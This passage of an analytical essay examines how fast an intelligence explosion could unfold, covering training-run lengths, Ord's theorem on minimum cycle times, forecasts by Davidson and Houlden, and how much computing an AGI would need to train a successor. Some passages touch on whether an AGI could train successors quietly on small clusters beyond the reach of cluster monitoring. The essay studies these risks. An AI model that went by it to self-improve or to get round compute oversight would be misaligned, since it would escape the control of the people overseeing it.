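The AI improves slowly at first. By day 60, each new operation is worth four of the original ones, but the AI's total effective training has risen by only 60%, because 60 days on half the chips doesn't add much to 100 days on all of them. The total reaches 2.5 times its starting value on day 100 and 13 times on day 200. (Davidson's text gives 100 times for day 200, which doesn't match the table beside it.)

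In these spreadsheets, an explosion is complete when the AI's ability becomes infinite. The table shows how many months that takes under different assumptions about how readily progress accelerates.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not reported |
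| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months of full automation unless training runs are already shorter by then, or unless more efficient inference and better post-training provide large gains without a new model.

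The 20% and the threefold delay come from different assumptions about what happens before AGI. The calculation that gives 20% assumes that training runs get shorter as research speeds up, so they are already short by the time software is improving ten times as fast as in early 2025. The spreadsheets instead combine research that fast with a training run as long as today's. This fits a case where a company automates its research suddenly and has had no earlier reason to shorten its runs.

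By late 2026, AI was already doing a growing share of AI research, which favours the gradual version. But companies still chose training runs of around three months for their largest models. If they keep doing so until research is fully automated, the spreadsheets will be more accurate.

### How much of the delay is waiting

In the spreadsheet with retraining, research gets only half the chips. Davidson writes that cumulative research would double in about 30 days with all the chips but takes about 60 days with half. This alone should make an explosion take twice as long, so much of the threefold delay seems to come from dividing the chips rather than from waiting for training.

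The published results suggest otherwise. For the table row where the pace doubles after three software doublings, Davidson also writes that software in both spreadsheets would take 35 days to double if the AI's labour stayed at its first-day level. In that row, software quality grows as cumulative research to the power 1.5, so it doubles once research has grown by 59%. That takes 35 days if research needs 60 days to double, but 18 days if research needs 30.

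The time to infinity also suggests that both spreadsheets start at the slower research pace. With the same formula, an explosion without retraining takes about four months at the slower pace and two months at the faster one, while Davidson's spreadsheet gives five months. If so, nearly all of the threefold delay comes from waiting for training to catch up with research. If the version without retraining had used all its chips for research, the gap would have been about sixfold, and dividing the chips would have accounted for a factor of two.

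A bigger problem is that the spreadsheet doesn't model training from scratch, despite the note's title. In the spreadsheet, the developer keeps training the same AI, and every new method works on it immediately. That is realistic for better data or better reinforcement learning methods, but a new architecture usually means starting again with random weights.

Training from scratch would take longer in this model. If the developer began a new run on day 60, with methods four times as efficient but half the chips, it would take 50 days to reach the effective training that the original AGI already had. By then, an AI that had kept training would have more than 2.5 times as much. Forethought's note mentions that Ege Erdil, who also studied how short a training run can be, has made a version where each model has to start from scratch, but the note gives no results from it.

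### If every doubling needs its own run

The 17-month calculation includes no training runs. Suppose that each of the nine doublings requires its own training run, and that research stops until the run finishes. One-month runs would extend the total from 17 months to 26, and three-month runs would extend it to 44.

In practice, much of the research can be done during the training runs. If doing both at once slowed neither, each step would take only as long as the longer of the two.

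| Length of each run | Months to nine doublings, research stops during runs | Months to nine doublings, research continues during runs |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 26 | 19 |
| Three months | 44 | 32 |

The figures in the last column are too low, because the older, less productive AI has to do the research until the new one is ready. Research and training may also compete for chips. The real delay would probably be between the figures in the two columns.

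One-month training runs hardly slow progress if they overlap with research, at least during the first few doublings, which each take longer than a month. Three-month runs start to hold back progress at the third doubling, which needs only 2.6 months of research. After that, faster research doesn't help unless the developer also shortens the runs or gets more out of each one.

A developer might try to save time by collecting two doublings' worth of ideas for each run. This would reduce the number of runs from nine to five, but the old AI would have to find the second set of ideas, which are about twice as hard, without help from a successor. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, the research would take 29 months instead of 17. If each run takes three months, the total is 44 months either way.

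The illustration is pessimistic in assuming that every doubling needs a training run, because more efficient inference also counts towards A, and some of those gains need only better code. But it is optimistic in starting from an AI that can already do all the research.

### Three years of progress in one

The most detailed forecast is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden. It begins when a company first uses AI to automate all of its AI research, and it assumes a fixed number of chips. Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, varying four uncertain quantities.

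They assumed that full automation initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They put the returns to research effort, r, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assumed that software can improve by a further 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero along the way. In their median case, doubling the amount of parallel labour makes progress only about 1.23 times as fast, far less than the 2.64 times in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

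The median for r depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because better training also makes AIs more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for post-training and scaffolding. They then reduced it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments wouldn't grow, to 1.7 because researchers couldn't keep moving to larger systems with untried ideas, and to 1.2 because the easiest improvements would be gone by 2030. Each step is reasonable, but someone who made slightly different guesses could easily end up below 1 or above 2.

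In the forecast, a year of progress means a year of overall AI progress at recent rates, with half coming from more computing and half from better software. Making three years of progress in one year through software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
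| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

These probabilities assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AIs have done, check that they are safe or get legal advice. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They are more confident that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now, and might be more than ten times. A thirtyfold speed-up would require a major change in how AI works, or far more room for improvement than they expect.

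Adding retraining to the model made almost no difference. The version with retraining assumed that software must double one extra time before the pace of progress doubles. The chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one was 57% with retraining and 56% without. For ten years of progress, it was 19% with retraining and 17% without.

Retraining slightly raises the chances, partly because the rule also works in reverse. When progress slows in a simulation, the developer can let training runs get longer again and use the efficiency gains for better models, so progress slows less sharply.

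I think the difference is small mainly because most of the speed in this forecast comes from the initial jump. If software progress becomes eight times as fast and stays there, a year brings eight years of software progress, or four years of progress overall, which passes the three-year mark without any further acceleration. With r at its median of 1.2, software would have to double about 20 times before the pace doubled. The pace would never get that far because r falls below 1 first, so changing 20 to 21 has very little effect.

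The retraining version tests whether training runs would weaken the acceleration, but leaves the initial jump unchanged. Davidson and Houlden say they allowed for training time when they estimated the jump. But the methods they list are mostly surveys and calculations about extra labour and limited computing power for experiments, and none works through a sequence of training runs.

This matters most for the four-month column. A developer whose training runs took three months could train only one successor in four months, and that successor would have to contain most of six years' worth of software progress. A 40% chance of that is hard to justify unless training runs take only a few weeks by the time AI takes over the research, or the AI can get most of the gains without a new large run.

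## What a minimum cycle time does to explosive growth

In the series behind Chan and colleagues' 17-month figure, software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months. Most simple models of an intelligence explosion also reach infinity in a finite time, because they let each improvement help with the next one instantly. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord finds that when each round of improvement takes time, growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the rounds keep getting shorter, with no minimum length.

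### How an equation reaches infinity

Suppose ability A grows at a rate equal to its own square, dA/dt = A², and starts at 1. Going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, going from 2 to 4 takes a quarter, and going from 4 to 8 takes an eighth. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1, A passes every number before t = 1. The solution, A = 1/(1 − t), has what mathematicians call a singularity at t = 1. Under ordinary exponential growth, dA/dt = A, every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many doublings would take forever.

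In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec solved the equation for powers between 1 and 2. If A grows at the rate A^1.01, it reaches infinity at t = 100. If the power is closer to 1 but still above 1, A reaches infinity later.

Moravec also found equations that grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity. They behave roughly like a process whose first doubling takes a month, its second half a month and its nth 1/n months. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … rises slowly but has no limit, so infinitely many doublings still take forever. If the nth doubling takes 1/n² months instead, infinitely many doublings fit into about 1.64 months. Ord thinks AI research could follow the slower pattern, for example if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. But equations of this kind produce that pattern only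 for a narrow range of values, and a small change in how quickly ideas get harder to find would produce a different one.

Few people, if any, take the infinities literally. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but it stopped fitting the population long before then, when birth rates fell. Modellers of AI similarly hope that their equations will fit part of an intelligence explosion before some limit takes over.

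### Why fixed steps never get there

Ord uses microphone feedback to show when a continuous equation is good enough. If someone holds a live microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are so short that people often don't hear them, but a step that includes a training run may last months.

Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 2, and every three months the latest AI produces a successor whose ability is the square of its own. Ability reaches 4 after three months, 16 after six, 256 after nine, and 65,536 after a year. After two years it is a number with 78 digits. This growth is extremely fast, but ability remains finite on every date, because only a finite number of three-month steps fit before that date and each step turns one finite number into another.

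Squaring A adds A² − A to it, so in a continuous version of this process, A grows at a rate of A² − A per three months. A reaches infinity after about two months, before the stepwise process has finished its first step. The two versions differ only in when an improvement starts to help with the next one.

A falling doubling time can wrongly suggest that ability will become infinite within a finite time. In the squaring example, ability doubles once in the first three-month generation and eight times in the fourth, so the average doubling time falls from three months to 11 days and keeps falling towards zero. But each generation still takes three months, so ability remains finite at any given time.

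### Ord's theorem

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive generations. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two things are true:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up without bound.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wrote puzzles about completing infinitely many steps. He calls the second the boundlessness condition.

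If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite total, ability can never exceed its starting level plus that total. But if the generation times have a finite total and the improvements don't, infinitely many generations finish before some date, and ability passes every level before then.

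Doing extremely well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two processes. In one, the nth generation takes 1/n as long as the first generation, and each generation multiplies ability by 2^A. In the other, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/n to ability. Only the second process reaches infinity in finite time.

Suppose both processes start at 1 and each one's first generation takes a month. The process that never reaches infinity gets to a number with 620 digits in just over two months. The other reaches infinity after about 101 months, but after 99 months its ability has risen by only about 415. For the first eight years, people would be in far more trouble with the first process. The theorem classifies processes by whether they eventually reach infinity, and one that never does can still be much too fast for people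 to handle.

### Machines that design faster machines

In some older models of an intelligence explosion, each generation took less time than the last, though these models were about chips rather than training. Ord credits a simple one to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals, a version of Moore's law. Suppose AIs take over the research behind these doublings, and the first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4, computers become infinitely fast after four years.

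Moravec put a similar idea into equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that computer speed is V = e^W, where W is the world's knowledge, so each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. When people do the research, W rises steadily and V grows exponentially. When computers do it, W rises at a rate proportional to V, which gives V = 1/(1 − t). In these units, t = 1 is the time human researchers would have taken to make computers about 2.7 times as fast.

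According to Ord, Moravec later noticed that the generation times can add up to a finite total even if speed doesn't double every generation. They do if the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Solomonoff assumes in his model that a doubling takes half as long when the researchers think twice as fast. That might be true of the thinking, but Moore's law has needed more and more researchers and money to keep going. A new generation of chips also needs factories, which don't get built twice as fast when their designers think twice as fast. Eth and Davidson's proposal to use efficiency gains for shorter training runs is a software version of the same loop. It avoids the need for new factories, but Ord expects the training time to reach a minimum there too.

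### A floor under the generation time

If the first generation after AGI took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into 24 months. Ability would reach infinity by then even if each generation added only one point.

If no generation can take less than a month, the first four still take 22.5 months, and each later one takes a month. If each later generation adds the same amount of ability, ability then grows linearly. If each doubles ability, it grows 4,096-fold a year. The minimum prevents ability from becoming infinite in a finite time in both cases, but the second is still an intelligence explosion by any ordinary standard.

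Ord thinks a floor on cycle time is very likely, because every kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time. For example, the updates in a training run have to happen in order, and a company has to find out whether the new model works. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* likewise gives time lags in the feedback loops as a reason to think an explosion is unlikely to be extremely sudden.

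Li and colleagues, who cite Ord's paper, have since proved a related result using the economic model that Chan and colleagues work with. They add a fixed delay between finding an idea and deploying it. With a three-month delay, for example, the AI workforce is only as good as the software of three months earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the current software. Without a delay, the model reaches infinity whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. But any fixed delay, even an hour, prevents this, however large r is. In the three-month example, the workforce during the first three months depends only on software that existed at the start, so it can make only finite progress. The same reasoning applies to every three months after that.

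Growth is still enormous with a three-month delay. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, the total number of times software has doubled eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that had improved a thousandfold would have improved about a millionfold six months later, and about a trillionfold six months after that. The delay would not stop this growth, though some physical limit presumably would.

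Li and colleagues' result assumes that every improvement to the workforce takes effect only after a delay, and they note that it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements also help at once. A real company runs several feedback loops together, some much faster than pretraining. If training a new model from scratch takes two months, but each day-long round of post-training makes the AI better at research, then the relevant minimum cycle time is a day. The retraining argument can use a minimum of weeks only if the faster loops soon stop producing gains, as Ord expects for an AI that redesigns its own scaffolding. The theorem therefore still depends on the second premise, that better weights come only from large-scale training.

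If that premise holds, a minimum cycle time of one month makes an intelligence explosion within days of AGI very unlikely, unless a much better model is already in training. It would still allow up to 12 generations in a year.

### Four phases

Ord finds it plausible that each generation will multiply ability by about the same factor. If each generation also takes some minimum time, the explosion has four phases.

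1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at the pace they set.
2. AI does more and more of the work and generations get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The third phase depends heavily on the factor staying constant. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, each generation will add proportionally less, and growth will slow before it reaches any ceiling. If the factor rises, as in the squaring example, growth will keep accelerating even though the generations no longer get shorter.

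The ceiling could be far below the best possible intelligence. Ord suggests that silicon chips, neural networks or training data might reach their limits first. AIs can't learn a skill well from data that contain very little information about it. The system's growing complexity could also make it harder to improve.

In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 podcast interview, Ord said that the exact shape of the curve may hardly matter if the ceiling is only slightly above the starting point. It also matters a great deal whether an exponential doubles every week or every decade, and he acknowledged that theoretical work often provides little evidence about the doubling time. He thought an intelligence explosion unlikely, mainly because AI research may still need major breakthroughs that AI can't supply. But he called an explosion quite plausible if AIs could completely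 replace human researchers, which is the case the retraining argument is about.

### A decade in a year

Ord's paper ends with a warning that makes much of its mathematics look less important. If AI made everything happen ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Ord thinks this alone would introduce many of the dangers.

A minimum cycle time of a month would hardly limit a tenfold speed-up, which requires a new generation about every five weeks if people need a year to produce each one. Even with a three-month minimum, a company could make ten years of progress in a year if each of its four models contained two and a half years' worth. That would be difficult, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

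### Why a short record can't settle it

In the example with shrinking generations, the first four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. A one-month floor would not change any of these times, so an observer could not tell from the first 22.5 months whether there is one. The next generation would take about three weeks without the floor and a month with it. Even if it took three weeks, there could be a lower floor at one week. The Zeno condition is about the total of all future generation times, so no finite list of past ones can show whether it holds.

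Measuring growth has the same problem. Ord imagines an AI whose ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, with 40%, 50% and so on, ability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and would never become infinite. Yet the first three months look like the start of a curve that reaches infinity, and under the usual economic equations they would be.

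To predict more than this, a forecaster has to assume a particular equation, and the forecast then depends on small differences in that equation. Growth reaches infinity if the power is 1.01 but not if it is 1, and no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. Ord therefore treats evidence of increasing returns as a reason to take an explosion more seriously, but not as proof that one has started.

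Li and colleagues calculated how much data an ideal observer would need for the easier task of telling steady growth from accelerating growth. The observer sees every useful idea as it arrives, and knows the starting pace and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. The table gives the number of ideas needed to keep the chance of error at 5% or less, assuming Chan and colleagues' exponents and no retraining delay.

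| How much each idea improves software | Ideas needed | Average time to collect them | Average time then left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| By 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Makes it ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | About 8 days |

The observer notices the acceleration while most of the explosion is still to come if progress consists of many small ideas, but only near the end if it consists of a few big ones. Real observers would do worse, because they see papers and model releases instead of ideas, often late, and they don't know how strong an acceleration to look for. Li and colleagues show that if the acceleration might be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas is enough to guarantee detection.

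Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players. The same improvement is exponential when measured by the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent. Switching between these scales doesn't change whether growth reaches infinity, because if a number rises without limit, so does its logarithm.

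Other scales can reach infinity without any remarkable change in the AI. The average time an AI works before making a mistake, for example, becomes infinite if it stops making mistakes on the tasks in the test, although its success rate has only reached 100%. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Ord notes that it could also become infinite for an AI that was still worse than people at creative work or at learning from a few examples.

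### Reporting generation times

Since growth figures alone provide so little information, Ord suggests it may be good policy to require frontier companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A steady fall from six months to three months to six weeks would be a reason to prepare for much faster progress. If the times stopped falling while AI did more and more of the research, that would be some evidence of a minimum generation time.

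The reports would need to define generation time carefully. Companies train models on overlapping schedules, so a regulator can't work out how long a generation takes from completion dates alone, like those of Anthropic's three unreleased models. The regulator would also need to know when each training run started, whether it started from an existing model, and which earlier model helped design it.

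## How much computing a successor will need

Part of the third premise of the retraining argument is that large-scale training takes a large cluster. If so, only a few companies and governments can train a successor, and an AGI can't quietly do it on a few rented chips. A developer needs computing both for the training run and for the experiments that show how to make the new model better than the old one.

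### How fast the requirement is falling

Researchers can seldom observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much of a model's ability comes from the size of its training run and credit better methods with the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several such estimates. In its simplest comparison, better methods cut the cost of matching GPT-2 at text prediction by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

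*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale and estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations could match an earlier run of 10²⁶ after log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. Other estimates give very different times.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Time for a tenfold saving |
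|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small runs | 1.5-fold | 5.7 years |
| Pretraining, frontier runs | 2.5-fold | 30 months |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 25 months |
| All of training, low estimate | 3.5-fold | 22 months |
| Ability on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 15 months |
| All of training, high estimate | 10-fold | 12 months |

These savings apply to matching an existing model, whereas a successor has to be better. But models can improve without larger training runs. If efficiency rises sixfold in a year and a developer keeps its runs at 10²⁶ operations, next year's model is as good as one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations using this year's methods.

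### Smaller runs at the frontier

Anthropic seems to have done roughly this in 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many of them far fewer. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Some AI laws use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold, and Grok-3 had already passed it in February 2025.

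Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on the same day that some of the smaller runs produced models that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI did more of the research, even if runs didn't grow much. But he also called computing an important foundation of AI research. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so their runs may be larger.

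A run below 10²⁶ operations can still be large. On 1,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, 10²⁵ operations take 289 days. Kaplan's disclosure is good evidence that successors don't need ever larger runs, but it doesn't show that anyone can train a successor on a small cluster.

Part of the saving came from post-training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training, so lower is better. Kaplan compared this loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. IT之家 gives these figures for four OpenAI models.

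| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their pretraining was almost equally good. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points on the public version of the index. If the two versions have similar scales, a 22-point gain would otherwise take about 30 times as much compute. This estimate leaves out the compute used for o3's post-training, so the net saving was smaller.

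OpenAI later returned to improving its pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi notes that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that loss then fell sharply by GPT-6.2. Toby Ord worries that the shape of this loss curve is a measurement artefact. Even if it isn't, the lower loss could come from a bigger run or a better method, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

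### Gains that appear only at large scale

The first two rows of the efficiency table come from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues report that the paper found pretraining methods had improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale.

A new method can save a larger share of the computing on larger runs. Suppose, for example, that whenever the old method needs C operations, the new one needs C^0.9. A run that used to take 10²⁰ operations now takes 10¹⁸, a hundredth as many. A run that used to take 10²⁶ now takes about 10^23.4, about a 400th as many. Someone who tested the method only on small models would underestimate its savings on large ones, and might not adopt it.

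This makes it harder to train successors on small clusters, because the methods meant to make smaller training runs possible help less when the run is small. Finding new methods also takes more computing, since some of the best ones look unimpressive in small tests.

If some software gains depend on larger training runs, a fixed stock of chips could also slow the search enough to stop an explosion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what would follow if software would have improved only half as fast had training runs never grown. That would halve r, the returns to research effort, so Chan and colleagues' value of 1.39 would fall to about 0.7 and progress would slow over time instead of accelerating. Forethought argues that data shortages won't stop an explosion, but concedes that this shortage of computing "could very plausibly" do so.

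### An AI that learns like a brain

Some people expect these figures to become irrelevant, because they think AGI will come from a completely different learning algorithm. Their main evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and on this view it runs a single general-purpose learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, which is tiny compared with a large model's weights. Yet people with the same basic brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for.

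Supporters of this view conclude that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. They expect that an AI with this core could reach human level by training on something like a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing used to train language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A single H100 could do a thousandth of that in about ten weeks.

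They also expect this AI to arrive suddenly. Until it was nearly finished, it would do little that language models couldn't already do, so few people would pay attention to it. Reaching superintelligence from there might take up to 30 person-years of further research over two years at most, and a single training run might even be enough. No AGI would need to train a successor first. A run might still last a couple of weeks, but tens of thousands of groups could afford one, and monitoring the world's large clusters would do little to stop them.

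Critics mostly accept that the brain proves better learning algorithms are possible, but they doubt that the first working version would need so little computing. An early version might need a thousand times as much computing as a brain, so it would first become useful on a large cluster. One critic expects someone to automate much of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Supporters reply that researchers would make the algorithm efficient while it still looked unimportant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a run that a few months of engineering could shorten.

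Another objection is that evolution keeps small changes that are useful on their own, so the brain's algorithm is probably a combination of many separately useful tricks. If there are twenty, engineers may find them one at a time, and AI would improve with each discovery. But engineers might find the tricks in a different order, and then AI might not improve until they have found the last one, just as a steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until it is complete.

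A model the size of the brain may also be too big for a gaming card. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each connection corresponds to one weight, and each weight takes up one byte, the model needs 100 terabytes of memory, or about 3,000 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. This estimate is rough, since nobody knows how many weights it takes to replace a connection.

Critics also expect developers to combine new ideas with language models, which would spread the improvement over a longer period. Supporters doubt that combining them would help, because an AI that automatically repeats what people say in a given situation may learn less than one that stops to ask what they mean. They compare language models to the older Go programs that AlphaGo overtook. A critic pointed out that this comparison suggests language models will automate a lot of human work before anything overtakes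 them.

The brain is strong evidence that training could take far less computation, but weaker evidence that the drop will be sudden. One rough estimate is that a brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, about 300 times fewer than a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers would achieve a 300-fold reduction in a little over three years without discovering a new kind of AI, and people could watch the decline as it happened.

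The sudden version also requires language models to stall before they can do AI research by themselves. That looks less likely now that AI agents can do much of the work of post-training small models. If an AGI based on a language model discovered a brain-like algorithm, it could train its successor on a few chips. This seems the most plausible way for the claim that training a successor needs a large cluster to become false soon after AGI.

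### The search costs more than the run

Finding improvements can take far more computing than using them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that didn't directly affect the weights of a public product. Chinese companies and the developers of the open OLMo 3 models seem to have divided their computing similarly.

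In these proportions, a final run of 10²⁶ operations comes with 9 × 10²⁶ operations of experiments. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 29 days for the final run and about 260 days for the experiments. A company that bought only enough chips for the final run would have to get its improvements elsewhere.

An AGI might choose its experiments better and so need fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking can replace experiments. They use the standard model of research, but split research effort F into computing for experiments, K, and labour, L:

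F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number γ sets the relative weight of the two inputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows enormously while computing stays the same, assuming both have equal weight and start at 1.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
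|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 |

If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a lack of computing, and an explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires only that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AIs contribute. An explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

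### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to do the same research as cheaply as possible will use about σ% more computing per employee. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

With computing as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing. In the other version of their model, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI model. If a frontier model takes ten times as much computing to train, the same chips can run only a tenth as many of these experiments. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would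 mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The answers differ because the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which looks like replacing people with chips. But frontier models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies paid for the experiments anyway, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

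The data can't show which version is right. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training. Epoch AI's estimate is much higher, with experiments taking nine times as much computing as final runs, though the two may define training differently. If the true ratio was constant, assuming the wrong one would not affect the estimates of σ. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one based on frontier experiments, because a constant ratio implies that the number of possible experiments never changed.

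That assumption also makes the second version look more reliable than it is. It tries to explain research computing per employee partly by training computing, but the researchers calculated research computing as a fixed share of training computing. The same numbers therefore appear on both sides, so a close fit is not surprising.

The first version has problems too. Its estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing. A σ below 1 would rule out an explosion unless ideas got easier to find, yet the two describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

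A lot depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. If AIs are only as good as people at predicting large runs from small ones, this raises the ceiling in the second version but doesn't remove it, so the conclusion still holds. If AIs kept getting better at such predictions, the ceiling would keep rising. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that better predictions would be hardest to achieve for the improvements that matter most at large scale.

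Kaplan's disclosure weakens one reason for pessimism. In the data up to 2024, near-frontier experiments took more computing because frontier runs kept growing. If a company keeps its frontier runs below 10²⁶ operations while buying more chips, it can run more near-frontier experiments each year. With a fixed number of chips, it could run more of these experiments by making its frontier runs smaller.

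### Which shortages could stop the acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in people, chips or data. They multiply three numbers:

- the percentage by which software improves when research effort rises by 1%
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI ability rises by 1%
- the percentage by which AI ability rises when software improves by 1%

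Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1: how strongly algorithmic efficiency responds to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to AI ability, and how strongly ability responds to algorithmic efficiency. The first is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when ability is measured on an exponential scale, on which one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies ability by about 2.7. The second must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

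Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with a recent Claude model. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is too high, but even a fourfold increase over 16 points is only about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They conclude that the feedback was too weak over this period to sustain an acceleration.

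The 9% is an average, and they believe the effect is growing. If productivity had doubled over the last four of those points, for example, each point would have raised it by about 19% (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), which is above the threshold. Nobody has measured the effect of a single point well enough to exclude this.

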